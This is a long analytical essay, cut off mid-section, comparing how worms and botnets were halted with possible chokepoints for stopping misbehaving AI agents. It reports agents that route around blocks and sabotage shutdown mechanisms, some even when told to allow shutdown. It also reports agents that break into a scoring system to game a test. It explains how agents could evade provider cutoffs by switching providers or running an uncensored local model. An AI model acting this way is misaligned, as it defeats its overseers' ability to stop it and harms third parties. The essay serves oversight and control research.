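# Chokepoints for halting a misbehaving AI agent, compared with those used against worms

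## What worms and AI agents depend on, and what makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a service or resource that runaway software depends on and that an identifiable party can withdraw. Network operators, hosting companies, domain registrars and courts have used chokepoints to contain worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves across the internet. They have blocked a kind of traffic, disconnected a hosting firm, or taken over the domain name where infected machines checked for instructions. Software companies and legislators are now looking for similar chokepoints for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions. Which of the old methods would work on agents depends on what each kind of software needs to keep running.

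"Chokepoint" also has a narrower meaning in AI policy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies it to the production, distribution and use of advanced chips, where governments could hold up the training of very large models. An agent that is already running uses a trained model, so the services that matter for halting it are those it needs while running.

### Worms and botnets

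A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish worms from viruses, which infect files and need a user to do something before they can spread further, but they concede that the line is not sharp.

Every worm needs vulnerable machines, and patching reduces their number. Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, infected about 360,000 of the roughly ten million computers running that software. Weaver and colleagues think these may have been nearly all the vulnerable machines reachable from the public internet.

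A worm also needs a network path to its next victim. It may find that victim by probing random addresses, working through a list its author prepared, or reading the addresses stored on the machine it has just infected. Random probing looks very different from ordinary traffic, so a device on the network can detect it and slow it down. A worm that reads stored addresses is much harder to spot locally, because it contacts only a few machines, all of them plausible destinations. Some worms send their whole program with the attack. Blaster, in 2003, first gained access to the victim machine, which then connected back to the attacking machine and downloaded the rest of the worm by a simple file-transfer protocol. Blaster therefore needed two open paths, and a network that blocked either one would have prevented the infection.

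Some designs need a third thing, a server or domain name that supplies orders. Botnets, which are large numbers of infected machines controlled by one operator, usually work this way. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, warned that whoever held enough machines could flood targets with traffic and steal or corrupt information on a large scale. The operator directs the machines through a command-and-control channel, and if the channel has a fixed address, a registrar or hosting company can take that address away. The machines stay infected, but the operator can no longer reach them. Weaver and colleagues point out that when copies pass the program directly among themselves and wait for no orders, there is no single source to remove.

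### One step of an agent's loop

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it use tools and act on other systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says agents "fundamentally rely on an AI model" to interpret their surroundings. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising that guidance, lists the other parts: inputs, tools, permissions, outside data, memory and outputs.

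In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes the model, which only produces text, from the software it depends on to act. If someone asks the model to send an email, it emits a request, and a separate program that holds the email account sends the message. That program is ordinary software, so ordinary measures will stop it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to test how its website performs with fifty thousand visitors at once. One turn of the loop goes like this.

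1. The program sends the model the task, along with a record of everything done so far. The model usually runs on its provider's servers, and the provider answers only requests that carry a valid key.
2. The model returns its decision as text: rent twenty servers and have them visit the site. Nothing has yet happened in the outside world.
3. The program makes the tool call. It signs in to a cloud company with the account's credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder use a service), and the cloud company bills the account.
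4. The cloud company returns a result, either the addresses of the new servers or a refusal. The program adds this to the record and calls the model again.

Five dependencies turn up in that one step, and different parties hold them.

| What the agent needs | Where it enters the loop | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference (running the model to get its next output) | Every model call | The model provider |
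| Compute for the agent's own program | Throughout | The cloud company or the agent's operator |
| Credentials | Model calls and most tool calls | The service that issued them, or the account's owner |
| Money | Paid tools, and the bill for the model | The bank, the payment company or the account's owner |
| Acceptance by other services | Every tool call that reaches outside | Each service separately |

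Perez also includes the processors and electricity that all of this depends on. Cutting the power stops whatever is running on the machine, but it may destroy logs that investigators need later.

Withdrawing any of these stops future steps but does not undo past ones. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already passed a payment instruction to another system. Halting the agent may not cancel the payment. In the website example, the twenty servers would keep sending traffic until someone shut them down too.

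### The whole program, or a call for every decision

A classic worm carries its whole program with it, so it can spread from one machine to the next without contacting its author or any supplier. Defenders therefore had to work on the machines it could infect and the paths it could use.

An agent that uses a hosted model keeps its tools and the record of its work in its own program, but it has to send a request to the model's provider for every decision. A task of two hundred steps therefore takes at least two hundred requests, any of which the provider can refuse. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, records that Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access for breaking its usage policy, although the company has not published its enforcement criteria in full. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that emergency controls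 may need to cut the link between agents and the infrastructure running their models, and that stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, according to Gulf News. The agency also advised organisations to keep agents and inference on separate systems where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, which should make the link easier to cut.

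Inference also differs from the other four dependencies because an agent can use it to work around the loss of the others. When a cloud company refuses a sign-in, the program passes the refusal to the model as text, and the model's next output may well name a different cloud company. A worm whose connection fails, by contrast, just moves on to the next address. Perez notes that a program that has lost one tool may retry, substitute another or send the task by a different route. An agent that loses the model gets no further output suggesting a way round, although tool calls already under way may still finish.

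An agent needs a model, but not necessarily one from a particular company. Most of the test agents in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models through a single interface. The customer picks a model by name, so an operator could switch providers by changing the name. One agent in the same experiments used a model that had been downloaded, stripped of its safety training and run on a single graphics card, so no provider could cut off its access.

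### Agents that do harm in the course of a task

The comparison with worms covers agents that cause harm while pursuing a task. It excludes agents that seek power, meaning resources and influence to use against human control. The website tester can do damage without seeking power. Suppose the site shares its hardware with a hospital's booking page, and the hosting company blocks the twenty servers to protect that page. The task still calls for fifty thousand visitors, so a model that treats the block as a technical fault may request twenty more servers with new addresses, which would take the booking page down.

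The incident that has most alarmed the industry, the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, seems to have been of this kind. According to investigators cited by Perez, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked. Experiments also partly support the restriction. Perez reports that in one benchmark of realistic, harmless-looking assignments, resistance to shutdown was among the least frequent forms of misbehaviour, at roughly 16%. A more typical failure was drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it does something it shouldn't.

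A task-driven agent may still work around an obstacle, including one that people put there on purpose. In more than a hundred thousand trials of thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their assignment, in up to 97% of runs for the worst of them. Some did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Perez rightly adds that the situations were artificial and that models often suspect a test. The trials show that the behaviour is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is. They are still enough reason not to treat a task-driven agent as inert. It is less likely than a power-seeking agent to have opened spare accounts in advance, but it may look for one as soon as its first account stops working.

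### Six tests for a chokepoint

How useful a chokepoint is against a worm or an agent depends on the answers to six questions. Several overlap with the framework in Perez, which covers what can be stopped, by whom, how quickly, with what collateral harm and on whose authority.

1. Does every copy of the software need it?
2. How many parties hold it?
3. How fast can they close it?
4. What collateral damage follows, that is, what harm to legitimate users?
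5. How easily can the software or its operator replace it?
6. Who may order it closed?

Blaster's download channel is a strong chokepoint on the first question, because no copy could complete an infection without it. Other worms spread in several ways, and Weaver and colleagues observe that some of the most successful got past defences that dealt with only one of them, however good those defences were. All agents need inference, but many spend money only on the model.

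The number of parties that control a chokepoint matters mainly because getting them all to act takes time. A single company can decide on its own to close an account, but a measure that involves every internet provider requires persuading each one, and any that refuse leave a gap.

How quickly a halt must happen depends on the software. Code Red took about twelve hours to infect nearly all the machines vulnerable to it, and Weaver and colleagues estimate that a better-built scanner could have done it in under fifteen minutes, which leaves almost no time for people to confer. The time available varies more for agents. Under OpenAI's new procedure, as described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, staff pause an agent that monitoring has flagged unless they can identify a false alarm within thirty minutes. That may be fast enough for an agent that drifts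 off course over a day, but not for the one in a scenario Perez describes, which sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The response is also delayed if nobody knows which agent is responsible. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga argues in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

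A service that every copy needs passes the first test, but many innocent users often need it too, so blocking it causes collateral damage. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for this sort of disruption to their daily work. The damage is smaller if the chokepoint's holder can identify the offender. Axios reports that a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft division lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking credentials. The claim that the halt also works against an agent that tries to evade it comes from MuleSoft itself.

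How long a block lasts depends on how quickly the lost resource can be replaced. An agent that loses one cloud account but can open another in a minute is delayed by only a minute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms, so that a rogue system would have trouble opening new accounts.

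The authority to order a closure is separate from the ability to carry one out. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's own head of IT should shut down an agent that runs inside business software, but doesn't settle the question. For agents in general, Perez finds that the developer, the deploying company and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it, and no single body has the legal authority to do so. The June order to Anthropic was an export-control measure.

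## The 1988 Morris worm, halted without established chokepoints

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers and served mainly American researchers. It is named after Robert T. Morris, the Cornell graduate student whom the *New York Times* identified as its author three days later. No agency could order it stopped across the whole network, and losing any one server or supplier would not have disabled every copy. Administrators still cleared it from most sites in about two days, mainly by making changes to their own machines.

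### Four ways in

The worm attacked VAX machines and Sun 3 workstations running versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it broke in. Sendmail, the program that delivered email, had a testing mode that would run commands sent in place of an address, and many sites had left it on. Finger, a service that gave out information about a machine's users, didn't check the length of requests, so an overlong one could overwrite part of its memory with the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, trying users' names, then a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the machine's online dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly guessed more than half of their passwords. Users could also list other computers from which they could log in without a password, and the worm read those lists and posed as the user.

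However the worm got in, it then placed a 99-line program on the victim machine and used that machine's compiler (the software that turns source code into a runnable program) to build it. The program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm, much as Blaster did in 2003. Every copy therefore needed a working compiler on the machine it was invading.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports a release time of 5:01 p.m. Eastern, based on mail logs at Cornell, though others believed that the worm started from a machine at MIT. It reached Stanford and the RAND Corporation at about nine o'clock and Berkeley an hour or so later. Before midnight it had infected machines at Princeton, Maryland, Dartmouth and an army research laboratory, and by two in the morning it had reached the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and Harvard. At the University of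 Pennsylvania, where none of the machines it tried was vulnerable, logs recorded 210 failed attempts over twelve hours.

### Overloaded machines and the figure of 6,000

The worm did its harm by infecting the same machines repeatedly, and contained no instructions to destroy anything. A new copy was supposed to check for another copy already running, and one of the two, chosen at random, would then quit. According to Spafford, one copy in seven skipped this check. A copy selected to quit first went on guessing passwords for some time, and copies that arrived together often failed to detect each other. Each remaining copy took up processor time and attacked more machines, including ones that were already infected. At the University of Utah, the number of processes waiting for the gateway machine's processor, normally below ten at night, climbed to 100 within an hour, and Princeton's main computer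 crashed.

Eichin and Rochlis, members of the MIT team that analyzed the program, think this flaw decided the outcome because administrators noticed the slowdown and looked for its cause. Computer experts told congressional auditors that a slightly better program could have stayed hidden for weeks while changing people's files.

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 machines, which is probably too high by a factor of two or more. Nobody counted the infected machines, but when a television crew asked MIT staff on Thursday evening how bad the outbreak was, the staff suggested that the worm had infected 10% of MIT's 2,000 machines. Eichin and Rochlis call this "a pure guess". Reporters applied the same percentage to all 60,000 computers on the internet, and some left out the explanation. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. Spafford's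 estimate of less than 5% of machines also gives a total under 3,000.

### Nobody to call

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which conducts audits for the US Congress, examined the response the following year. The internet consisted of more than 500 networks, each with its own sponsor, and according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), no organisation was responsible for the whole. Each site handled its own security, and the person managing the machines was often a researcher doing so part-time. There were no emergency plans, and people who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Manufacturers had no quick way to get repairs to customers, and more than a month after the worm struck, several had reportedly still not supplied fixes for sendmail and finger.

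Central monitoring did not make up for the lack of established chokepoints. The Defense Communications Agency ran a monitoring centre for MILNET, the military's unclassified network. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the centre did not notice the worm because its traffic looked like routine activity, and the centre received no calls until early Thursday.

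Like an agent running on a downloaded model, the worm also did not depend on a command channel that defenders could have cut. It included code to contact one computer at Berkeley after roughly every fifteenth infection, but a programming error kept it from ever sending anything. The MIT team spent part of Thursday night trying to work out what this code was for.

### Thursday's improvised cures

Researchers at Berkeley had identified two of the worm's routes by 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday and began shutting down services as a precaution. At about 2:30 a.m., Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center wrote to a mailing list of network specialists, "We are under attack." Just before 6 a.m., Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent the first repair, which disabled sendmail's testing mode, to the same mailing list and to public newsgroups. He also suggested that administrators rename the compiler and the linker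 so that the worm could not find them. This turned out to be more useful than the repair because it worked against every method of attack, including those that nobody had yet discovered.

The sendmail repair alone did not keep the worm out. Livermore installed it on one machine, reconnected that machine as a test, and saw the worm return. The same thing happened at Purdue that afternoon, and Spafford, who worked there, sent out a warning. He complains that people at Berkeley and MIT had known of the problem for more than twelve hours without publicising it.

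Defenders also needed to understand the worm's attack on the finger program. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked it out at about eight on Thursday morning and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. Groups at MIT and Purdue each worked it out at about six that evening. A mail error kept Purdue's explanation from leaving the campus, but MIT telephoned its findings to Berkeley. Bostic sent out repairs for both programs that evening, but they were corrupted on the way, and many sites did not receive good copies until Friday.

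People at Purdue found a simpler fix that night. The worm always tried to build itself as a file called "sh" in a directory for temporary files. It checked for an ordinary file of that name, but not for a directory. An administrator could therefore block the infection with one command, without knowing how the worm got in, by creating an empty directory called "sh" there. The compiler then had nowhere to put its output.

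Eichin and Rochlis compared the measures that sites tried:

| Measure | Effect on the worm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the network entirely | Very effective | Often inconvenient |
| Turning off mail | Ineffective | Disrupted local users and sites that relied on them to pass mail on |
| Repairing sendmail | Worked only with other fixes | None for ordinary users |
| Renaming the compiler and linker | Effective | Some inconvenience |
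| Creating the "sh" directory | Effective | Failed attempts still used processor time |
| Changing passwords | Worked only with other fixes | Fell only on users with weak ones |

Two of the effective measures resemble closing a chokepoint because they removed things every copy of the worm needed, the compiler and the temporary directory. But each machine had its own compiler and directory, and no single party could remove them everywhere. Administrators had to apply the fixes thousands of times, and each had to hear about them first.

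### What disconnection cost

Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network or shutting down machines. Livermore cut its connections in the early hours of Thursday, Boston University cut its external links, and SRI International, a research institute in California, shut down more than 120 machines at midday. Others turned off only their mail after learning that the worm was arriving through it.

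Eichin and Rochlis call the second choice a serious mistake. The worm could still come in through finger or a guessed password, while news of the repairs was blocked. Sites that relayed mail for others also cut off the sites that depended on them. Complete isolation kept the worm out, but it kept information out too. The two groups that did most of the analysis, at Berkeley and MIT, never cut their outside connections. Los Alamos, which had no Unix expert, received its first repair late on Thursday, along with conflicting advice about which repair to trust. Nobody had a way to check that a repair was genuine. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, it had trouble convincing the man who answered that he wasn't talking to the worm's author.

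The most valuable message of the night was also delayed. At 3:34 on Thursday morning Andy Sudduth of Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned, posted an anonymous warning with three steps for stopping the worm. One step was to repair finger or turn it off, and Wang did not work out the worm's attack on finger until more than four hours later. Eichin and Rochlis say that the message spent 20 hours stuck at a mail relay and another six on its way to MIT, but the time stamps they reprint show that it arrived at 5:59 on Saturday morning, some fifty hours after Sudduth sent it. Most sites were already clean by then. Eichin and Rochlis suspect that the relay was switched off for most of the crisis, while Spafford blames overloaded machines and networks. Both probably contributed. Spafford's own machines at Purdue were so slow on Thursday morning that he could not read Bostic's first message until he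 had the system restarted.

The nearest thing to a chokepoint was the set of gateways, called mailbridges, that joined MILNET to ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network. A single agency, the Defense Communications Agency, could close them. It did so at 11:30 on Thursday morning and reopened them at eleven on Friday. The closure came too late to do much to keep the worm out of MILNET, because the worm had infected the army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, on the military side, almost twelve hours earlier. Closing the gateways on Wednesday evening might have protected much of MILNET, but the agency had not yet heard of the worm.

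### Why volunteers could halt it

Attendees of the government's review on 8 November credited the "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than federal staff, with stopping the worm. Many of these scientists knew one another and could telephone when email failed. They were also able to act because Berkeley, unlike most suppliers, distributed the source code of its software. By luck, several experts who helped analyze the worm were in Berkeley for a Unix workshop.

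They were also working on a program that did not change. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) compared three reconstructions of its code and found that they agreed in all but minor details. He could not rule out that someone had released a special version on a few chosen machines, but thought it highly unlikely. A trick that worked at Purdue would therefore work anywhere else and keep working, whereas an AI agent might have found a way round it.

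Stray copies of the worm continued to attack machines until early December, but they could not re-enter a machine once its administrator had closed all the routes. Sites could therefore recover at different speeds, and some did not reconnect for more than three weeks.

The Morris worm's program was reconstructed almost exactly and much of the response survives in dated mail, so the explanations of why particular measures worked or failed are reliable. The judgement that the response went well, however, comes largely from people who took part in it. One outbreak is also too few to tell how often volunteers would succeed in others. This worm was noticeable because it slowed machines down, and it did no lasting damage; a two-day response would have been far too slow if it had erased files.

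### The founding of CERT

Participants in the 8 November review unanimously agreed on eleven recommendations. They wanted a coordination centre that sites could reach at any hour, a response team chosen in advance, and a bank of telephone lines to broadcast repairs if the network went down. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had created ARPANET, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

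Accounts disagree about the date of the decision to create CERT, but in both the worm was a main reason for it. GAO, which interviewed DARPA officials, says mid-November. Spafford places the decision after 29 November, when an intruder broke into a MILNET machine through ARPANET and officials immediately cut the links between the two networks again. That closure was much faster than the first, but it led to 48 hours of rumour, partly because the Defense Communications Agency described it as a test.

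CERT consisted of a coordination centre with a staff of five, plus more than 100 specialists who had agreed to be on call. It gave administrators the contact point they had lacked, collected information about flaws and repairs, and was meant to coordinate the response to the next emergency. However, GAO notes that CERT "has no authority". It could recommend that a site install a repair or disconnect a machine, but the site's own managers still decided whether to do it.

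## Port filtering by internet providers during the 2003 Slammer worm

In 1988 administrators had to stop the Morris worm on their own machines, one site at a time. By 2003 most traffic between organisations crossed commercial internet providers' networks, so a provider could discard a worm's traffic in transit without touching the machines at either end. Many providers did so on 25 January 2003, when the Slammer worm (also called Sapphire) spread among database servers around the world.

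### Ports, packet filters and Slammer

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet carries the address of the destination machine and a port number, which identifies the program that should receive it. Web servers traditionally listen on port 80, and the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns domain names into addresses, uses port 53. The packet also carries the sender's port number, so that a reply can reach the program that sent it.

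A packet filter is a rule on a router that drops packets whose header fields match given values. On the night of the outbreak, someone posted such a rule to NANOG (2003), the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group. It dropped 404-byte packets sent to port 1434 over UDP, a protocol for sending single messages without first opening a connection.

Microsoft's SQL Server listens on that port for enquiries. AusCERT's *Serious Worm Activity update* (2003), which reprints a British government alert, explains that a client program sends a one-byte message there to find out how to connect. The connection itself often uses port 1433. The enquiry service had the same kind of flaw the Morris worm had exploited in finger, so an overlong message could take over the server. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but many administrators had not installed it.

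Slammer fitted into a single packet. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm's code took up 376 bytes, or 404 with the packet's headers. Slammer sent itself to random addresses as fast as the infected machine's network link allowed, on average about 4,000 times a second, whereas the Code Red worm had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer.

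Slammer's simplicity made it easy to filter. Every copy had the same length and went to port 1434, the only port through which the worm could reach the flaw. Few people needed to use that port across the open internet. Moore and colleagues call this "the idealized situation" for filtering.

### How fast the worm grew

The technical report *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) estimates the worm's growth by counting the packets that reached monitored blocks of addresses and scaling up to the whole internet. The best record came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, although logging there failed after two minutes and forty seconds. The report finds that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red took about 37 minutes to double.

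Worms that probe random addresses follow the logistic equation, which epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. If *i* is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, then

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta\, i\,(1-i)$$

Here β is the number of new machines that each infected machine infects per second while almost all the others are still uninfected. The factor (1 − *i*) slows growth as more probes reach machines that already have the worm. For random probing, β = *rN*/2³², where *r* is the number of probes per second from each infected machine, *N* is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses.

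At the start (1 − *i*) is close to one, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/β. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each would take about 138 seconds if growth never slowed. Under the full logistic equation, half the machines are infected at that point and 90% about 27 seconds later.

The measurements are fairly consistent. With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. About 88,000 machines, a plausible number, would give the measured 8.5 seconds. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but they treat this as a minimum because mistakes in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored addresses.

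Slammer's spread slowed sooner than the equation predicts because its own traffic clogged the networks. It reached its peak of 55 million probes a second in about three minutes and had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

### Who filtered, and when

The worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday (00:30 in New York), and operators were soon exchanging reports. In *Level3 routing issues?*, an operator signing as hc (2003) reported that a router had locked up, and another participant's filter was matching 94% of all packets. By 06:59, Richards (2003), in *New worm / port 1434?*, had shut off a hosting customer whose outgoing traffic had suddenly jumped from its usual 0.25 megabits per second to 70.

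Moore and colleagues say that many sites were filtering port 1434 within an hour. Some providers seem to have taken longer. Leber (2003), of the provider Hurricane Electric, told the list at 08:12 that his company had "temporarily had to block" the port. At 10:11, Call (2003), of the smaller company ATGi, had just blocked it at all his network's external connections; the worm had made up almost 20% of his traffic. BetaNews' *MS SQL Server Worm Cripples Internet* (2003) reports that the major providers began blocking the port by mid-morning. The British alert, timed at 13:50, says that most providers were now filtering and that overall traffic was falling.

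The official alerts only recommended filtering, and neither Leber nor Call mentions an order or a clause in a customer contract. Operators disagreed about whether they were entitled to filter. Someone writing as alex at yuriev.com (2003) argued that customers should decide whether to filter their own traffic or pay their provider to do it. Another participant replied that many customers could not do it. John Kristoff, who ran a university network at the time, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that providers commonly saw their job as moving packets, not acting as their customers' firewall.

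In practice, providers filtered because of congestion. Sean Donelan told NANOG in March 2003 that the backbones (the large networks that carry traffic between other networks) had dropped the worm's packets to manage excessive traffic rather than to protect users. On that view, a provider didn't need its customers' consent, because it was keeping its own equipment working. But one hosting company told a NANOG contributor that it had no interest in stopping worm traffic because it could bill for it.

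### The legitimate traffic that was lost

The filters also blocked port 1434 queries from the programs of people who used SQL Server across the internet. An operator in NANOG's *Is it time to block all Microsoft protocols in the core?* (2003) expected customers to call on Monday morning asking why they couldn't reach their databases. Networks that also blocked port 1433, as the British alert advised, cut off the database connections themselves. Blocking 1433 probably didn't help, since the flaw was on 1434, and a workaround notice on the security mailing list Bugtraq said there was no evidence that it did.

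The filters also blocked traffic unrelated to databases. A computer that sends a DNS query picks a temporary port number for the reply, and if it picks 1434, the filter drops the reply. On the day of the outbreak, Steve Bellovin predicted in *is udp port 1434 now useless?* (2003) that programs would fail at random for this reason. Airey (2003), in *SQL Slammer*, estimated the odds at about one in 64,500 for each DNS query, but noted that a large organisation makes thousands of queries.

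Such losses were rare enough that most people didn't notice them, so there was little pressure to remove the filters. Twenty years later, Kristoff monitored about 300 machines around the internet for several weeks and saw no Slammer packets. Yet a DNS query he sent to Northwestern University from port 1434 still failed, while the same query from port 1433 worked.

### Congestion relieved, infection not prevented

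Moore and colleagues conclude that filtering "did nothing to limit the worm's spread" because even the earliest filters came long after the worm had reached almost every vulnerable machine. A few networks had blocked port 1434 before the outbreak, which could have kept the worm out, but Kristoff says such filters were uncommon.

The filters were much better at relieving congestion, which is how Slammer did its damage. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the trouble began inside the affected organisations, where one or two infected machines could fill the link to the outside. A filter at the provider's end of that link could not keep outgoing traffic off it, so the site had to filter on its own router or unplug the machines.

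Filters also appear to have limited reinfection. Slammer existed only in memory, so restarting a server removed it, but an unpatched server could catch it again from any machine still sending copies. Lewis (2003), an administrator at the provider Atlantic Net, blocked incoming traffic to port 1434 after the third customer infection in the weeks following the outbreak, and saw no further cases. Simpson wrote that some operators had removed their filters and then put them back, and that the infection rate had not fallen after three weeks. These are a few operators' impressions, but they are consistent with thousands of infected machines remaining online.

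Slammer was also easy to notice. If it had stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, the researchers think it would have taken hours or days to identify the attack. The worm could then have stayed on 75,000 machines for later use, leaving internet providers no traffic to filter.

### How fast and how widely filters would have to work

Before the outbreak, Moore, Shannon and colleagues had completed a study, *Internet Quarantine*, of whether better filtering could contain a worm. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine sending ten probes a second. They ran each simulation at least 100 times and measured how far the worm had spread after 24 hours. Because averages would hide the runs in which the worm spread unusually fast early on by chance, they reported the level that infections stayed below in 95% of runs.

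"Internet Quarantine: Requirements for Containing Self-Propagating Code" compares address blacklisting, which drops all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which drops any packet containing the worm's characteristic code. In the first set of simulations, every machine on the internet applied the filter. To hold infections to 1%, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection, but content filtering could begin up to two hours after the first infection. A blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine, whereas one description of the worm covers all its copies. The port 1434 filter likewise covered every copy of Slammer with a single rule.

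Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. Slammer was close to this rate after adjusting for its smaller number of potential victims. Only the product of *r* and *N* matters in the equation, so Slammer's 4,000 probes a second among 75,000 machines equal about 830 a second among Code Red's 360,000.

The simulations then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. The researchers placed Code Red's actual victims on a map of 11,582 separate networks and applied content filtering after two hours:

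| Who filters | Share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Customer connections in 75% of networks, chosen at random | More than 25% |
| The 20 best-connected providers | A minority |
| The 40 best-connected providers | Less than 5% |

Filtering by a few large providers contained the worm better than filtering by thousands of smaller networks, because large providers carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest were on almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Against a worm sending 100 probes a second, however, even the top 100 could not keep infections below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted, because the worm spread along the roughly 1% of paths that bypassed them.

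These results are optimistic, since all the filters in the simulation start at the same time and never block legitimate traffic. They still suggest that containing Slammer would have required an automatic system that could recognise a new worm within two minutes and was already installed at nearly all the large providers.

### Port 1434 and the six tests

Slammer needed port 1434 to spread, though not to keep running, and neither the worm nor its author could switch to another port. Blocking the port caused little collateral damage. A provider could block it on its own network without asking anyone but could not make other providers do the same, so thousands of networks each had to decide whether to act. Even the quickest took most of an hour to stop the worm, which needed only ten minutes to spread.

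### Why agents have no port 1434

An agent's traffic looks like ordinary web traffic. When it queries a hosted model, signs in to a cloud account or visits a website, it normally sends an encrypted web request to port 443, which browsers also use for shopping and banking. A carrier that closed port 443 would cut its customers off from most of the web. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking Slammer's port could have done more harm than the worm if Slammer had used the port for DNS or for web pages.

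Some sites filtered Code Red, which used the web port, by having their Cisco routers search incoming web traffic for the worm's characteristic text and drop only the connections that contained it. That method fails against agents because encryption hides the content from the carrier. Even without encryption there would be no fixed text to search for, since the model composes each request from scratch. An agent also doesn't need to produce a flood of traffic like Slammer's, and even a long task may take only a few hundred web requests. *Internet Quarantine* notes that worms which hide in existing patterns of communication might defeat most practical ways of detecting them, and an agent's requests blend into ordinary web traffic even when it isn't trying to hide.

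A carrier can still see each packet's source and destination addresses, and often the domain name. If somebody has identified the machine an agent runs on, the carrier can block that machine's address. This has the same drawback as blacklisting in the simulations, because an agent that rents another server gets another address, which somebody then has to find. A block can also protect a particular target. In the website-testing example, the network serving the hospital's booking page could drop everything from the agent's twenty servers.

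Carriers could instead block the addresses of the company that provides the model. This would stop an agent that contacts the company directly, but it would also cut off the carrier's other customers who use that model, since the carrier can't tell the agent's encrypted requests from theirs. An agent that reaches the model through an intermediary such as OpenRouter would be unaffected, because its packets go to the intermediary's address. An agent that runs the model on its own machine would also be unaffected.

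Filtering is more useful close to the agent than at the internet provider, because an organisation can restrict its agents to a short list of permitted destinations, whereas a public carrier could not impose such a list on its customers. Limits on volume also work without any knowledge of content. After Slammer, Kristoff left port 1434 open but capped the UDP traffic that each part of his university's network could send outside at a tenth of the connection's capacity. A similar cap on web requests would slow an agent that floods a site with simulated visitors, but not one that does harm with a single payment instruction.

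## Cutting off the Russian Business Network, Atrivo and McColo

An internet carrier can refuse to serve a customer even if it can't tell harmful packets from ordinary ones. Between November 2007 and November 2008, carriers cut off three hosting companies that researchers accused of sheltering criminals. None of the carriers is known to have had a court order, and most of the evidence came from security researchers and a newspaper.

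### How a hosting company reaches the internet

A hosting company rents out servers, or space and addresses for its customers' own servers. It buys connections to the rest of the internet from larger networks, called upstream carriers. Each carrier announces to neighbouring networks that it can deliver traffic to the company's addresses. Those networks pass the announcement on, and soon routers everywhere have a route to the servers.

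Depeering means that a network's upstream carriers stop carrying its traffic. (Strictly, peers are networks that swap traffic without payment, but operators also use "depeering" for dropping paying customers.) When one carrier stops announcing the network's routes, traffic shifts to another carrier if the network has one. Once the last carrier stops, nobody outside can reach the network's servers, although they keep running with their data intact.

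Botnet operators often kept their command-and-control servers at such companies, so depeering the host cut the infected machines off from their orders.

### The Russian Business Network, November 2007

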